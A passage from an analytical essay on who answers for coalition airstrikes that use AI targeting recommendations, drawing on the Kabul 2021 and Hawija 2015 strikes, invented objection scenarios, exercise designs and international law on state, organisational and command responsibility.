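Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, separates traceability from accountability. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct how a system reached a result, using its logs and the history of its data. Accountability means that a particular human must answer for the consequences. A log can supply evidence for that, but somebody with the power to act on the answers still has to read it and question Reed.

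If the coalition files Holt's record and nobody opens it, Reed never has to explain why the caller must have meant the hotel, even though all ten fields are correct.

Filler also argues that decisions made with AI can be easier to trace than purely human ones, because the software can record what information people considered and which options they rejected. This is partly right, since software can record which page Reed opened and which button Reed pressed, but not whether Reed considered the basement.

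Keeping more records can make people feel less responsible. Filler uses the phrase "moral car wash" for layers of computation, confidence scores and procedural checks that let leaders feel that a killing was technically authorised rather than their own decision. An approval form with six signatures could have the same effect. Filler also warns that senior leaders may claim they knew too little, which pushes the blame down to their subordinates. Naming only the officer who pressed the button would make this easier, so the record should also name whoever set the deadline and the default rule.

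### What investigators could reconstruct in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, three days after a bombing at Kabul airport killed 13 American troops and many Afghan civilians, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla. The strike killed ten civilians, including seven children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. No ally held a red card, and published accounts don't mention an AI recommendation, so the case is useful only for showing how far investigators can work backwards from records.

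In a briefing that September, U.S. Central Command (2021) traced the car from 8.52 in the morning, when it reached a compound that the military associated with Islamic State, to the strike at 4.53 in the afternoon. As many as six drones watched the compound that morning. In the 36 hours before the strike, the team received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, some of which conflicted with what the drones showed.

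The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, then spent 45 days on a review and interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had taken part directly, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He established that the team had been suspicious of a stop at a suspected Islamic State site and of the handover of a computer bag, because the airport bomber had used such a bag. Said concluded that confirmation bias, the habit of reading new facts as support for an existing belief, had affected the team. But he said only that the step linking the intelligence to that particular house and car "likely broke down". If the team had written down its reasons for the link that day, he might have been able to give a firmer answer.

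The video showed a child at the compound two minutes before the launch. Said told reporters that the child's presence was "100 per cent not obvious" unless someone was looking for it, according to Dawn's *US watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike that killed 10*. The NZ Herald reported that the team would most likely have reconsidered the strike if it had known about a child. The recorded video therefore shows what the team could have seen, but investigators still had to ask people what they had noticed.

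The closest thing to an objection was a warning from outside the room. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* cites reports by CNN and The New York Times that CIA analysts had signs of children at the site, but that a communications breakdown kept the information from reaching the team in time. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the supporting teams could add context only through a secure chat. The published findings do not establish who sent the warning, when, or who should have read it.

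Outsiders also have difficulty identifying who decided. Coffee or Die reported that General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, attributed the decision to the strike cell's commander, who was on the ground in Kabul. Air & Space Forces Magazine places the strike cell itself in Qatar. Both could be true, but a spokesperson would not discuss who had authority to fire.

The New York Times used a freedom of information request to obtain 66 partly redacted pages of Central Command's first investigation into the strike. According to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*, six of nine witnesses had learned almost immediately that the strike might have killed civilians, and within three hours analysts believed that three children were dead. Three days after the strike, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff still called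 it "righteous".

McKenzie said he was "fully responsible". In December the Pentagon announced that it expected no action against anyone because there was "not a strong enough case" for personal accountability (CBS News, *No troops will be charged in Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*). Said had found no crime or negligence. The president of Ahmadi's aid group asked how there could have been a mistake if no one acted wrongly. This can happen when many people each make a small, honest error. But Said's full report was classified and the public received a one-page summary, according to The Intercept (2021), so outsiders could not check whether it had happened in this case.

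### Names, secrets and seconds

An analyst who contradicts a colonel may worry about her next posting. In *Transforming in Contact*, Samuel (2026) recommends secure channels and legal protection from retaliation for staff who report unsafe systems. He is a physician writing about American government agencies, and his proposal doesn't cover objections to an individual strike. In a coalition, Holt may also come from Country B while Reed comes from Country A, whose laws may not protect Holt.

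The record could show a number instead of her name, and an officer outside the chain of command could hold the key. Reed could send questions to her through that officer, who would still know who had objected. But this takes time, and if only one analyst read the intercepted calls, everyone will know who it was. The coalition could also check a year later whether people who objected received worse assessments than their colleagues. Reed's name should stay visible to everyone entitled to read the record, because Reed used the authority to overrule her.

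National secrecy is a bigger obstacle to sharing. Holt's objection reveals that somebody can listen to telephone calls in the town, and the country that intercepted them may not want every partner to know. The partners could handle such records in three ways.

| Arrangement | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure to all partners | Anyone can spot an error and question the answer | Officers leave out secret reasons or write vague ones |
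| Sealed national records | Officers can write frankly | The country under suspicion decides whether to open its own file |
| Independent access | Cleared inspectors can compare every country's file | Governments must agree to it beforehand, and the public must trust findings it can't check |

Independent access is the best of these for investigating a death, but it is too slow to help the next pilot. The partners could combine it with a short shared entry, such as "Possible families in basement, applies to any country, overruled by Colonel Reed". The source of the warning would stay in the national file. Each country could also give its partners a same-day digital fingerprint of the file, a short code calculated from its contents. Altering the file later would produce a different code, so the partners could detect the change.

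Samuel proposes a similar combination for American agencies, with logs that reveal tampering and access rights granted in advance to inspectors general and congressional committees. He would also require suppliers to let investigators see their records, which matters if a company owns the planning software. A coalition would have to negotiate such rights with several parliaments.

The Kabul strike shows why outsiders are worth including. New York Times reporters used security camera footage to trace Ahmadi's day and identified him a week before Central Command admitted its mistake. One of them explained in Yellowstone Public Radio's *America used airstrikes to wage war with minimal risk to its troops* (2022) that they later obtained the drone footage and worked out that it showed a civilian driving around Kabul doing his job. Just Security raises the idea of an outside oversight board for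 drone strikes, but notes that similar proposals have failed in the bureaucracy.

Nobody can type ten fields in 90 seconds, but the software can fill in seven of them, including the time, the versions, the image of the screen, and the author and capacity, which it takes from Holt's login. Holt chooses a category and says one sentence aloud, and Reed does the same when answering. Anything they add later should have its own timestamp, because people remember their doubts differently once they know how the strike turned out.

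The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit based on the experience of 49 specialists, recommends stricter documentation for AI systems that pose higher risks. It also suggests a recorder, like an aircraft's black box, for malfunctions and what the people involved experienced. Scaling the paperwork to the risk saves time, but the risk rating may be wrong, so the coalition should keep the automatic fields for every strike and reserve the longer written explanations for difficult ones.

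### Five Australian drafts

The Cove article about the commander with 90 seconds to decide also offers five draft procedures for units to try. It presents them as examples to prompt further work and reports no trials.

| Procedure | What happens |
|---|---|
| Call-and-response | The operator states the recommendation, confidence score, model and source of the data, and the commander acknowledges each |
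| Bias flag | Someone tags a recommendation whose training data is suspect |
| Second pair of eyes | A second officer must authorise strikes above a set threshold |
| Legal officer's script | The lawyer asks five questions, and the commander acknowledges them |
| After-action trigger | The unit keeps a record of the model, its confidence, the checks and any flag |

The call-and-response would be good evidence of what the commander heard, but it would not show that the commander understood it, since a person can repeat "point nine four" without knowing what it means.

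The bias flag, the oddest of the five, covers data of unknown origin, recommendations from a partner and recently updated models, according to The Cove. It "does not stop the strike", but it requires more documentation and can trigger a review afterwards. People may report a vague doubt more readily if doing so doesn't cancel an attack, and the flags could reveal a pattern over many strikes, such as a model that got worse after an update.

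But a later review can't help the people in the building. The flag also creates extra work for the unit, which gives tired staff a reason not to raise it. In a coalition that uses one partner's software, every other partner's recommendations would carry the "partner-provided" flag, and the commander would soon ignore it. The 2019 remarks about the Minab school were likewise filed and didn't stop anything.

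The coalition could keep the flag for general doubts about data, and require an answer before the strike when someone doubts a fact about the specific target. A flagged strike on a building could wait by default. The article's other procedures already partly do this. A partner's recommendation can require a second officer, and the lawyer's script includes a question about which flags apply.

Review by a second officer is the most likely of the five measures to change a decision. The article suggests that units specify the second officer's rank and role, the threshold and the longest permitted delay. They should also specify what happens if the two officers disagree or the second one does not answer in time. The second officer should look at the file before hearing the first one's opinion.

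In the script, the lawyer asks about the target's lawfulness independent of the AI, the expected harm, the source of the data and Australia's rules of engagement. The last question, "If you had ten more seconds, what would you ask before authorisation?", is excellent because it lets the officer raise a doubt they might otherwise keep quiet. But the sample questions total 76 words. A lawyer who speaks three words a second needs about 25 seconds to ask them, which leaves five of the 30 seconds for answers. The officers would have to learn the questions by heart and answer them by number.

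The after-action record would help investigators judge the software more than the people involved. As described, it does not include who objected, how much time was available or why the objection was overruled. The article ends by reminding officers, "You can say no", and a unit that tries the procedures should add a place to record refusals.

### Planting faults in an exercise

Organisers can test the whole procedure, as well as the effect of different deadlines, by planting faults in target files during an exercise. The faults might be an old picture, a school listed as a barracks, a mistyped national rule, a confidence score attached to the wrong building, or a target reassigned without the first country's reason for refusing it. Most files should be sound, so that reviewers can't score well by objecting to everything. The organisers should keep a list of the faults and use a copy of the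 database not connected to real operations, in case a false entry is left in afterwards.

Samuel suggests counting how many decisions staff escalate on ethical grounds in exercises. That count is easy to collect, but a team that escalated sound targets and missed the bad ones would score well. If the organisers plant faults in the exercise, they know which objections were right.

In an invented test with 60 faults, the organisers measure three stages.

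| Stage | Faults | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer opened the page with the fault in time | 54 | 90% | 80% to 95% |
| A reviewer objected to the fault | 48 | 80% | 68% to 88% |
| A named person answered with a reason before the strike | 36 | 60% | 47% to 71% |

Reviewers therefore object to 48 of the 60 faults. Six escape because nobody opens the page in time, and six because the reviewer misses them or keeps quiet. Of those 48 objections, 12 go unanswered. Hiring more reviewers would not fix this last problem, the largest of the three, because the people responsible are those who should have replied.

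The interval is a reminder that 60 faults is a small sample. Wilson's formula, a standard method for percentages, gives it as follows:

```
p = 48/60 = 0.80,  n = 60,  z = 1.96
centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)                       = 0.782
margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)        = 0.100
interval = 0.782 ± 0.100, or about 68% to 88%
```

The true rate for similar reviewers and faults could plausibly be as low as two in three or as high as seven in eight. If a rival procedure caught 42 of 60 faults, or 70 per cent, the coalition could not be confident that the first was better. It would need to test each procedure on about 290 faults to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between catch rates of 70 and 80 per cent. Partners could reach that number by pooling results from several exercises.

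The formula also assumes that the faults are independent, which they will not be if one tired officer reviews 20 of them. It does not account for the fact that people in an exercise may expect faults and look harder than they would during routine work.

The average can hide a serious weakness. If there were 12 faults of each of the five kinds, reviewers could catch 48 of the 60 and still miss every school listed as a barracks, the kind of error most like the one at Minab. The organisers should therefore report the results for each kind of fault.

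They can use the same exercise to compare ways of working, for example by giving half the teams a "red team", people who sit with the strike team and actively question its conclusions. Said's review of the Kabul strike recommended one, according to TribLive. The AutoPractices Project recommends testing whether users can understand and interact with a system, as well as whether it works technically, and having independent experts do some of the testing.

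Outsiders should also test the records. The organisers, who know the right answers, could give 40 records to three officers from another command and ask who made each decision, in what capacity and why. If the officers name the correct person for 31 records, the other nine records have failed, and the organisers can look for the field that misled the officers. Some strikes will have gone ahead under the default rule without anyone answering. An outsider who names the officer on duty for one of these strikes is blaming that officer for a decision the partners made weeks earlier, when they adopted the rule.

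### Warning signs and innocent explanations

Between exercises, staff can check the records for patterns that suggest people have stopped objecting or reviewers have stopped reading, though each pattern can also have a harmless cause.

| Warning sign | Possible problem | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals for weeks | People are afraid to object or nobody is looking | Planners know the national limits, or software blocks unsuitable strikes first | Count the automatic blocks and plant a fault in the next exercise |
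| One category for everything | Officers pick whichever is quickest or safest | The partners face one recurring problem, such as old pictures | Compare the category with the free text |
| Approvals faster than anyone can read the file | Officers approve without reading | The officer studied the same file yesterday | Look for earlier openings of the file and any changes since |
| One person makes most of the objections | Colleagues leave the risk to that person | That person handles the hardest targets | Compare officers who review similar files |
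| The same reason for every overruling | Someone is pasting in an answer | The same mistaken objection keeps arriving | Read the objections beside the answers |
| Objections arrive after the strike | The warning gets stuck on its way | Analysts learn new facts from pictures of the damage | Compare the time of the evidence with the time of the message |

For the third sign, a file of 600 words takes two and a half minutes to read at four words a second. An approval after 20 seconds should be questioned, unless the officer has seen the file before and it has not changed since.

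Staff should investigate these signs by reading a sample of the files. Commanders should not set a target for the number of refusals, because officers will probably meet it whether or not anything is wrong with the strikes.

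## Who is legally responsible after an objection

An investigator can learn from a good record who objected to a strike and who went ahead with it. Deciding who must answer for the deaths takes a separate inquiry, and several parties may be responsible. State, criminal and political responsibility each have their own test, so a court can hold a country responsible without convicting anybody, and a minister can lose office over a lawful strike.

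| Kind of responsibility | Who answers | Test | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | A country | The act was the country's own and broke its international obligations | Apology, compensation |
| International organisation | NATO or the UN, for example | The act was the organisation's own and broke its obligations | Compensation, though legal immunity often keeps the organisation out of court |
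| Individual criminal | A pilot, commander or official | The person committed a crime, with the state of mind that the crime requires | Prison |
| Political | A minister or government | Whatever parliament and voters decide | Inquiry, resignation, lost election |

### When an act belongs to a country

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, has written two sets of articles on attribution of conduct, one for states (2001) and one for international organisations (2011). Neither is binding in itself, but both are highly influential. *Understanding the Challenge of Legal Interoperability in Coalition Operations* (Goddard, 2017) explains what they mean for countries that fight together.

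A country is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its own obligations. Two countries can therefore take part in the same strike while only one of them breaks the law. When Goddard wrote, the United States had joined none of four major treaties on the conduct of war and on banned weapons, while 21 of its 27 NATO partners had joined all four.

Attributing a military act to a country is usually the easy part of establishing responsibility. Armed forces are organs of the state, so whatever they do on duty is the country's act, even if a pilot disobeys the rules of engagement. If two air forces bomb a building together and both countries had a duty not to, each country is responsible in its own right.

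As an exception, a country that borrows another's forces is responsible for their conduct, but only if it has exclusive direction and control of them. Goddard's example of a body that passes this test is the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, a British court that some Commonwealth countries use for final appeals. Soldiers rarely pass, because their own government can usually still discipline them, veto a task or bring them home. In *Jaloud v. Netherlands* (2014), a case about a fatal shooting at a checkpoint in Iraq, the Dutch troops had taken their daily orders from a British headquarters. The European Court of Human Rights still attributed their conduct to the Netherlands, which had kept full command and set its own rules on the use of force.

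A country can use a red card to stay out of a strike that it thinks unlawful. But because it kept the right to refuse, it will struggle to blame the coalition's commander for the strikes that its forces do carry out.

An act can also be attributed to two countries if the troops followed instructions from both. This could happen if one country's general chose the target and another country's officer approved it for the jets to strike.

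### Three cases about control

The UN and NATO can be held responsible for their own acts because each is a legal person separate from its members. An ad hoc coalition usually is not, so only its member countries can be held responsible. Under the 2011 articles, the conduct of troops lent to an organisation counts as the organisation's own if it has "effective control" over that conduct. This depends on who controlled the particular act in practice, regardless of the terms of the transfer. Courts have reached very different results on this point.

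In *Behrami*, children in Kosovo found cluster bomblets left over from NATO's 1999 bombing. One exploded, killing a boy and blinding his brother. The family brought a case against France, whose troops in the NATO-led Kosovo Force had allegedly failed to mark or defuse the bomblets. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2007 that clearing them was the job of the UN's administration in Kosovo, so any failure was the UN's.

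The court decided the case together with that of Saramati, whom the Kosovo Force had detained without trial. Detention was within the force's mandate, so the court had to decide whose act it was. It found that NATO had effective command of operations, but that the UN Security Council, which had authorised the force, kept "ultimate authority and control". It therefore attributed the detention to the UN alone. The International Law Commission and many others criticised this test, because a body can have ultimate authority over a force without playing any part in the force's actions.

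In *Al-Jedda* (2011), the same court held that the detention of a man in Iraq was attributable to Britain and not to the UN. British troops had held him for more than three years without charge. As in *Saramati*, the Security Council had authorised the multinational force to which the troops belonged. But the force had existed before the authorisation, its chain of command had not changed afterwards, and the UN had taken no control over it. Goddard reports that commentators find the distinction from *Saramati* tenuous. The court also avoided deciding whether its earlier test had been wrong, by finding that the UN had neither effective control nor ultimate authority.

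When Bosnian Serb forces took Srebrenica, in Bosnia, in July 1995, a Dutch battalion under UN command had a compound nearby. The battalion made the brother of Hasan Nuhanović, a UN interpreter, leave the compound. Their father had permission to stay but left too, and Bosnian Serb forces killed both men. In *Nuhanović* (2013), the Supreme Court of the Netherlands attributed the eviction to the Dutch state. The government in The Hague had been closely involved in the evacuation and could have prevented the eviction if it had known in time. The court left open whether the UN was also responsible.

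In *Saramati*, the UN's remote authority was enough to relieve the countries that sent troops of responsibility, but the Dutch court in *Nuhanović* found that a government's power to step in was enough to keep it responsible. If other courts follow the Dutch reasoning, a country that can veto a task will almost never lose effective control of its forces. Other courts may not follow it, because it comes from one country's court and the European court has never overruled *Saramati*. Goddard advises governments to assume in nearly all cases that they may have to answer for their own troops.

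### One country refuses, one stays silent and one strikes

In another invented case, the three countries have different roles from those in the telephone exchange story. The coalition is considering bombing a flour mill where the enemy may be storing rockets. Country A supplied the pictures of the mill. Its red card holder refuses to send A's jets because the latest picture shows families sheltering inside, but A's drone keeps sending live video to the coalition. Country B, which has a seat on the board that approves targets, says nothing. Country C's jets bomb the mill and kill 30 civilians.

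The bombing is C's act, because C's pilots dropped the bombs. Whether it was also a breach depends on what C's officers could reasonably have known, the precautions they took, and whether they expected excessive harm to civilians. If C acted lawfully, A and B cannot be responsible for assisting it, because there was no wrongful act to assist.

If C did break the law, a country that helped it could also be responsible under Article 16 of the 2001 articles. The helper must know the circumstances of the act and contribute significantly to it, and the act must be one that would also be unlawful if the helper did it. For the mill, a claimant would have to show the following.

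| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A knew about the families and knew that C was going ahead | B's officers had learned about the families, and had not merely received an unread file |
| Contribution | The pictures or the video helped significantly, even if C could have managed without them | B provided something that the strike used, such as fuel or an airbase |
| Control | None for assistance. To make the bombing A's own act, A's crew must have carried out part of it, perhaps by guiding the bomb, or C's jets must have been acting on A's instructions | None for assistance. To make the bombing B's own act, C's jets must have been acting on B's instructions, which a seat on a board does not prove |

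A's red card kept its jets out of the attack, but it doesn't settle whether A helped in other ways. It could even count against A, because the reason A gave for it proves that A knew about the families. If A had switched off the video and told C to stop using A's pictures, the claim against A would be weak, because A would have contributed only before it knew. A left the video running, so a claimant has evidence of both knowledge and contribution.

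A might reply that it left the video on so that C would see the families and call off the strike. That would be a good answer under the International Law Commission's commentary, which requires the helper to intend to assist the wrong. Critics call this requirement too strict. In a 2007 case about genocide in Bosnia, the International Court of Justice said that the helper must at least have been aware of the perpetrator's specific intent. How much a helper has to know in less extreme cases is unsettled.

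A's reason for refusing also matters. If A refused because the strike would be unlawful for any country, A would be helping with something that it was also forbidden to do. But if A refused because of a treaty that binds only A, perhaps one banning the type of bomb that C was using, Article 16 would not apply, because the bombing was lawful for C, though the treaty might have its own rule against assisting. An objection category that separates "unlawful for anyone" from "unlawful for us" would therefore help a court as well as the commander.

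B's silence is not normally a contribution. But if the partners had agreed that silence means consent, and B's tanker refueled C's jets because nobody in B's office had answered, the fuel could count as B's contribution. A claimant would still have to prove what B knew. Goddard notes that a country that chooses not to ask what its partner is doing arguably escapes responsibility under Article 16, which gives officers a reason not to ask. The Geneva Conventions also oblige countries to "ensure respect" for their rules, but governments disagree about whether this means they must try to restrain their partners.

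If NATO had run the operation, a claimant could also argue that NATO had effective control of the strike. Even if it did, C might still be responsible, because under the commentary to the 2011 articles one act can be attributed to both an organisation and a state.

### The Dutch strike on Hawija

Around midnight on 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed a factory in Hawija, in northern Iraq, where Islamic State made car bombs. The explosives inside caused a second, far larger blast that destroyed homes well outside the target area. A Dutch commission of inquiry under Winnie Sorgdrager found that at least 70 civilians had died. *Dutch apologies are an important step for Hawija residents*, by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, puts the number at 85 or more. The Netherlands Ministry of Defence (2025) received the commission's report in January 2025, nearly ten years after the strike.

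According to the report by the Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija (2025), the formal Dutch red card holder was the commander of the Dutch detachment in Jordan, who had delegated the job to two pilots at the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar. The pilots could approve a strike if the estimate predicted no civilian deaths. Otherwise they had to refuse or consult their superiors. They had arrived in mid-May, about three weeks before the strike, to replace an officer who had been working 16 hours a day on average without a day off. The coalition had been developing the target since December.

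Neither pilot had a lawyer or an intelligence specialist to advise him in Qatar. The Dutch legal adviser was in Jordan because the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, restricted access to the centre. The Dutch also had no secure way to send pictures from Qatar to Jordan. The Five Eyes had partly relaxed the restriction by February, but the Dutch lawyer did not start in Qatar until late June. An intelligence specialist followed in 2016. Denmark had sent both kinds of adviser from the start. A Danish official told the commission that when the Danes refused a mission, it was usually because their intelligence officer had judged the information not good enough.

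The two pilots asked the Americans to move the attack from nine in the evening to just before midnight, when fewer people would be in the streets. The commission called this careful. The later hour could do little to protect families at home near an explosion much bigger than anyone had planned for. The Dutch and their partners knew that the factory held explosives and that a second blast was possible, but the intelligence services had missed how much was there.

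Once a planned strike of this kind began, a Dutch red card holder could not intervene and sometimes had no drone footage to watch. The pilots typically released their weapons from too far away to see whether civilians were near the target. Jeanine Hennis, then defence minister, nevertheless told parliament that the pilot could have called off the attack. The commission found that the pilot had no say in the matter, according to DutchNews' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025).

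The Netherlands took the target and all of its intelligence from an American-led process. The Dutch limit of no expected civilian deaths was therefore only as reliable as an estimate that the red card holders could hardly check. In *Kabinetsreactie rapport commissie Sorgdrager* (2025), the Dutch cabinet accepted that its staffing in Qatar had been inadequate and had added to the risk. It also pointed out that the commission had not concluded that better staffing would have changed the outcome. A lawyer and an intelligence specialist might have asked how much explosive was in the factory, but they might have received the same wrong answer.

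The strike is fairly simple to attribute to the Netherlands. An American-led headquarters had operational authority over the F-16s, but they remained Dutch forces under Dutch rules of engagement, much like the troops in *Jaloud*. Relying on an ally's intelligence does not make a Dutch strike American. The United States might share responsibility for supplying the target, but only if the strike was unlawful, which the commission left to the courts to decide. An American military investigation found that the commanders had met their legal obligations, and the Dutch government says the strike was lawful. Victims and relatives were suing the Dutch state in The Hague when the cabinet responded in March 2025.

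Political accountability came slowly because the Dutch parliament did not have the facts. The morning after the Hawija strike, the Dutch detachment commander ticked "no" on a form that asked about suspected civilian harm, because he had seen no "hard evidence", according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025). Journalists established four years later that the Dutch had carried out the attack.

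Prosecutors received details of the strike before the public did. Brekelmans (2025), then defence minister, told parliament in *Antwoorden op feitelijke vragen over de Reactie Commissie Sorgdrager F-16 videobeelden Hawija* that the ministry gave them the target file, video of the attack and the American investigations for a fact-finding inquiry in November 2017. Another video, which a Dutch jet had taken the morning after the strike, was missing, and the ministry had said that someone recorded over it because it showed nothing important. It turned up at a military base in March 2025, weeks after the Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija had reported, and showed an industrial area "completely wiped out". The commission published an addendum the following January (Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija, 2026), and the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, was still debating it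 more than eleven years after the strike.

The government denied liability, but after a vote in parliament it agreed to spend €4 million on the region. The money went to international agencies for development projects, although victims had wanted individual payments, and the commission judged the help "too little and too late". The cabinet apologised in March 2025. Shafaq News' *Netherlands admits “error” in deadly 2015 Hawija airstrike* (2026) reports that Brekelmans went to Iraq in January 2026 and apologised for "an error based on inaccurate intelligence". NL Times (2026) reports that the ministry still maintains the strike was legally justified. A government can apologise for a strike and also call it lawful, because the law of armed conflict does not forbid every attack that kills civilians.

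When Dutch F-16s returned to the campaign in 2018, the officer who could refuse now had a team that included a pilot, a lawyer and an intelligence officer. The Dutch government also plans to sign letters of intent with its usual partners so that they agree before an operation how to report civilian casualties.

### When a mistaken strike is a crime

To convict someone over a strike that killed civilians, a criminal court needs proof of what that person intended or knew. Under the Rome Statute, it is a war crime to attack civilians intentionally, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive harm to them. A pilot who honestly believes that the flour mill contains rockets and no people has neither state of mind.

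| What C's officers did | C's responsibility | Their criminal liability |
|---|---|---|
| They checked new pictures and watched the mill for a day, but the families stayed out of sight | Probably none | None |
| They received A's warning about the families and nobody opened it | C probably failed to take feasible precautions | Possibly none, though they may face military discipline |
| They read the warning, believed it and bombed 30 people to destroy two old rockets | C broke the law | They may have committed a war crime |

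The difference between the second and third versions also matters at Minab, where a UN mission alleged a war crime because it thought the failure to check the school "went beyond negligence".

A commander who orders a crime is directly responsible for it. Command responsibility applies when a commander fails to prevent or punish a crime by subordinates. Additional Protocol I requires commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches. Superiors are responsible if they knew, or had information that should have led them to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and they did not take all feasible measures within their power.

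Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets four conditions for a military commander:

1. Forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime that the International Criminal Court can try.
2. The commander knew about the crime or, in the circumstances, should have known.
3. The commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, punish it or refer it to the authorities.
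4. The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

The test for civilian superiors, such as ministers, is harder to meet. They must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them.

Software complicates the first condition, because a program is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. Suppose the software labels the mill a rocket store with a confidence score of 0.94, and the officer who approves the strike believes it. If that officer has committed no crime, there is normally none for the commander to have prevented, so the commander's liability would not fill the gap in responsibility. The international lawyer Bo (2025) observes in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that many people treat this liability as a cure for any such gap that AI creates. ("AWS" stands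 for autonomous weapons systems.)

The commander's knowledge also has to be about crimes, not just mistakes. A commander who has read that the software is wrong one time in ten does not yet know that anyone is committing crimes, though using it without further checks could still make the country responsible for poor precautions. But a crew that approves every recommendation, even when the camera shows children, may be committing crimes, and a commander who learns of this and leaves the crew on duty has been warned about them.

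Whether a commander could have prevented a crime depends on when they could have acted. Nobody can stop a strike four seconds after the software recommends it, but the commander could have suspended the software the day before, replaced the crew or required a second review. The military lawyer Miller, quoted in Devitt (2022), defines meaningful human control of a weapon as "the control necessary for commanders to satisfy this obligation", meaning their duty to prevent and suppress violations.

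Control is weaker in a coalition. C's general cannot put A's pilots on trial, but can stop giving them targets and report them to A's government. A's red card holder has no authority over C's pilots, so Article 28 would not make that officer responsible for their crimes.

### Whether AI leaves nobody responsible

Some lawyers and philosophers fear a responsibility gap, in which a machine helps to kill civilians unlawfully but no person had enough knowledge or control to be guilty. Bo's article is a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who does not think this is a special problem. Heller argues that soldiers already make honest mistakes and missiles already malfunction without anyone going to prison. He thinks AI is a concern only if it widens this gap, and he expects machines to misidentify fewer targets than people do.

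Heller is right that an honest mistake should not become a crime just because a computer was involved. But as Bo points out, Heller's comparison of humans with machines needs figures for human error in targeting, and these are lacking. Bo also rejects the comparison itself, because armies mostly use humans and machines together and their errors are linked.

At the invented mill, a contractor training the software might have labelled every flat-roofed building with lorries outside as a depot. The software then flags the mill, an analyst who has 90 seconds accepts the label, and a commander approves the strike because the analyst accepted it. Bo cites the term "forced error" for a mistake like the analyst's, which earlier faults in the system made inevitable. Everyone involved can blame somebody else. Bo quotes two writers who describe the same habit in strikes without AI, where the planner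 blames the commander's demands and the commander blames the intelligence.

When Bo wrote, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an AI targeting system, so she was forecasting what courts would do. She expects prosecutors to rely less on proof that someone meant to kill civilians and more on failures to supervise and risks that people could have foreseen. Courts would also have to decide whether programmers and the officials who review new weapons can be guilty. Some cases may still collapse because nobody can establish why the software produced its answer.

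Filler blames institutions for any gap in responsibility. If commanders have less time to decide during an attack, their responsibility moves to earlier decisions about designing the system, writing the rules of engagement and authorising its use. A commander who approves a system that nobody can reliably understand in the conditions where it will operate is already at fault. He compares this to a navy captain who loses her command after her ship negligently collides with another, even though she was asleep at the time.

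Filler's argument about where to look for fault is persuasive, and the Hawija commission took a similar approach when it criticised how the Dutch had staffed their post in Qatar. But the captain only loses her job. A military can dismiss a commander for running an organisation badly, whereas a criminal court has to find that the commander committed a crime. The argument therefore closes the gap in moral and professional responsibility more than the gap in criminal law.

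Another danger is that courts and the public will blame whoever was nearest when responsibility is unclear. Bo cites research showing that investigators and the public went on blaming pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying. Devitt uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. She also writes of "cooked apples", good soldiers whose organisation has put them where they cannot decide well. In her view, people deserve blame only if they understood the situation, could intervene and were free to choose, so someone with bad information is not to blame unless it was their own doing.

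State responsibility covers some of what criminal law leaves out. A court can order a country to pay compensation without finding any officer guilty, and the country is responsible for the acts of its analysts and staff officers as well as its pilots. Claimants still have to prove that the strike broke the law, which can take a long time when the defendant holds the evidence, as in the Hawija case.

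Before an operation, a coalition could use Devitt's conditions to check each post whose holder has the power to refuse. The Dutch red card holders could refuse a strike beforehand, but they had little means of judging the intelligence and no power to stop a planned attack once it had begun. If a government leaves a post with these limits, the officials who decided how to staff it should answer for what its holder could not have known.
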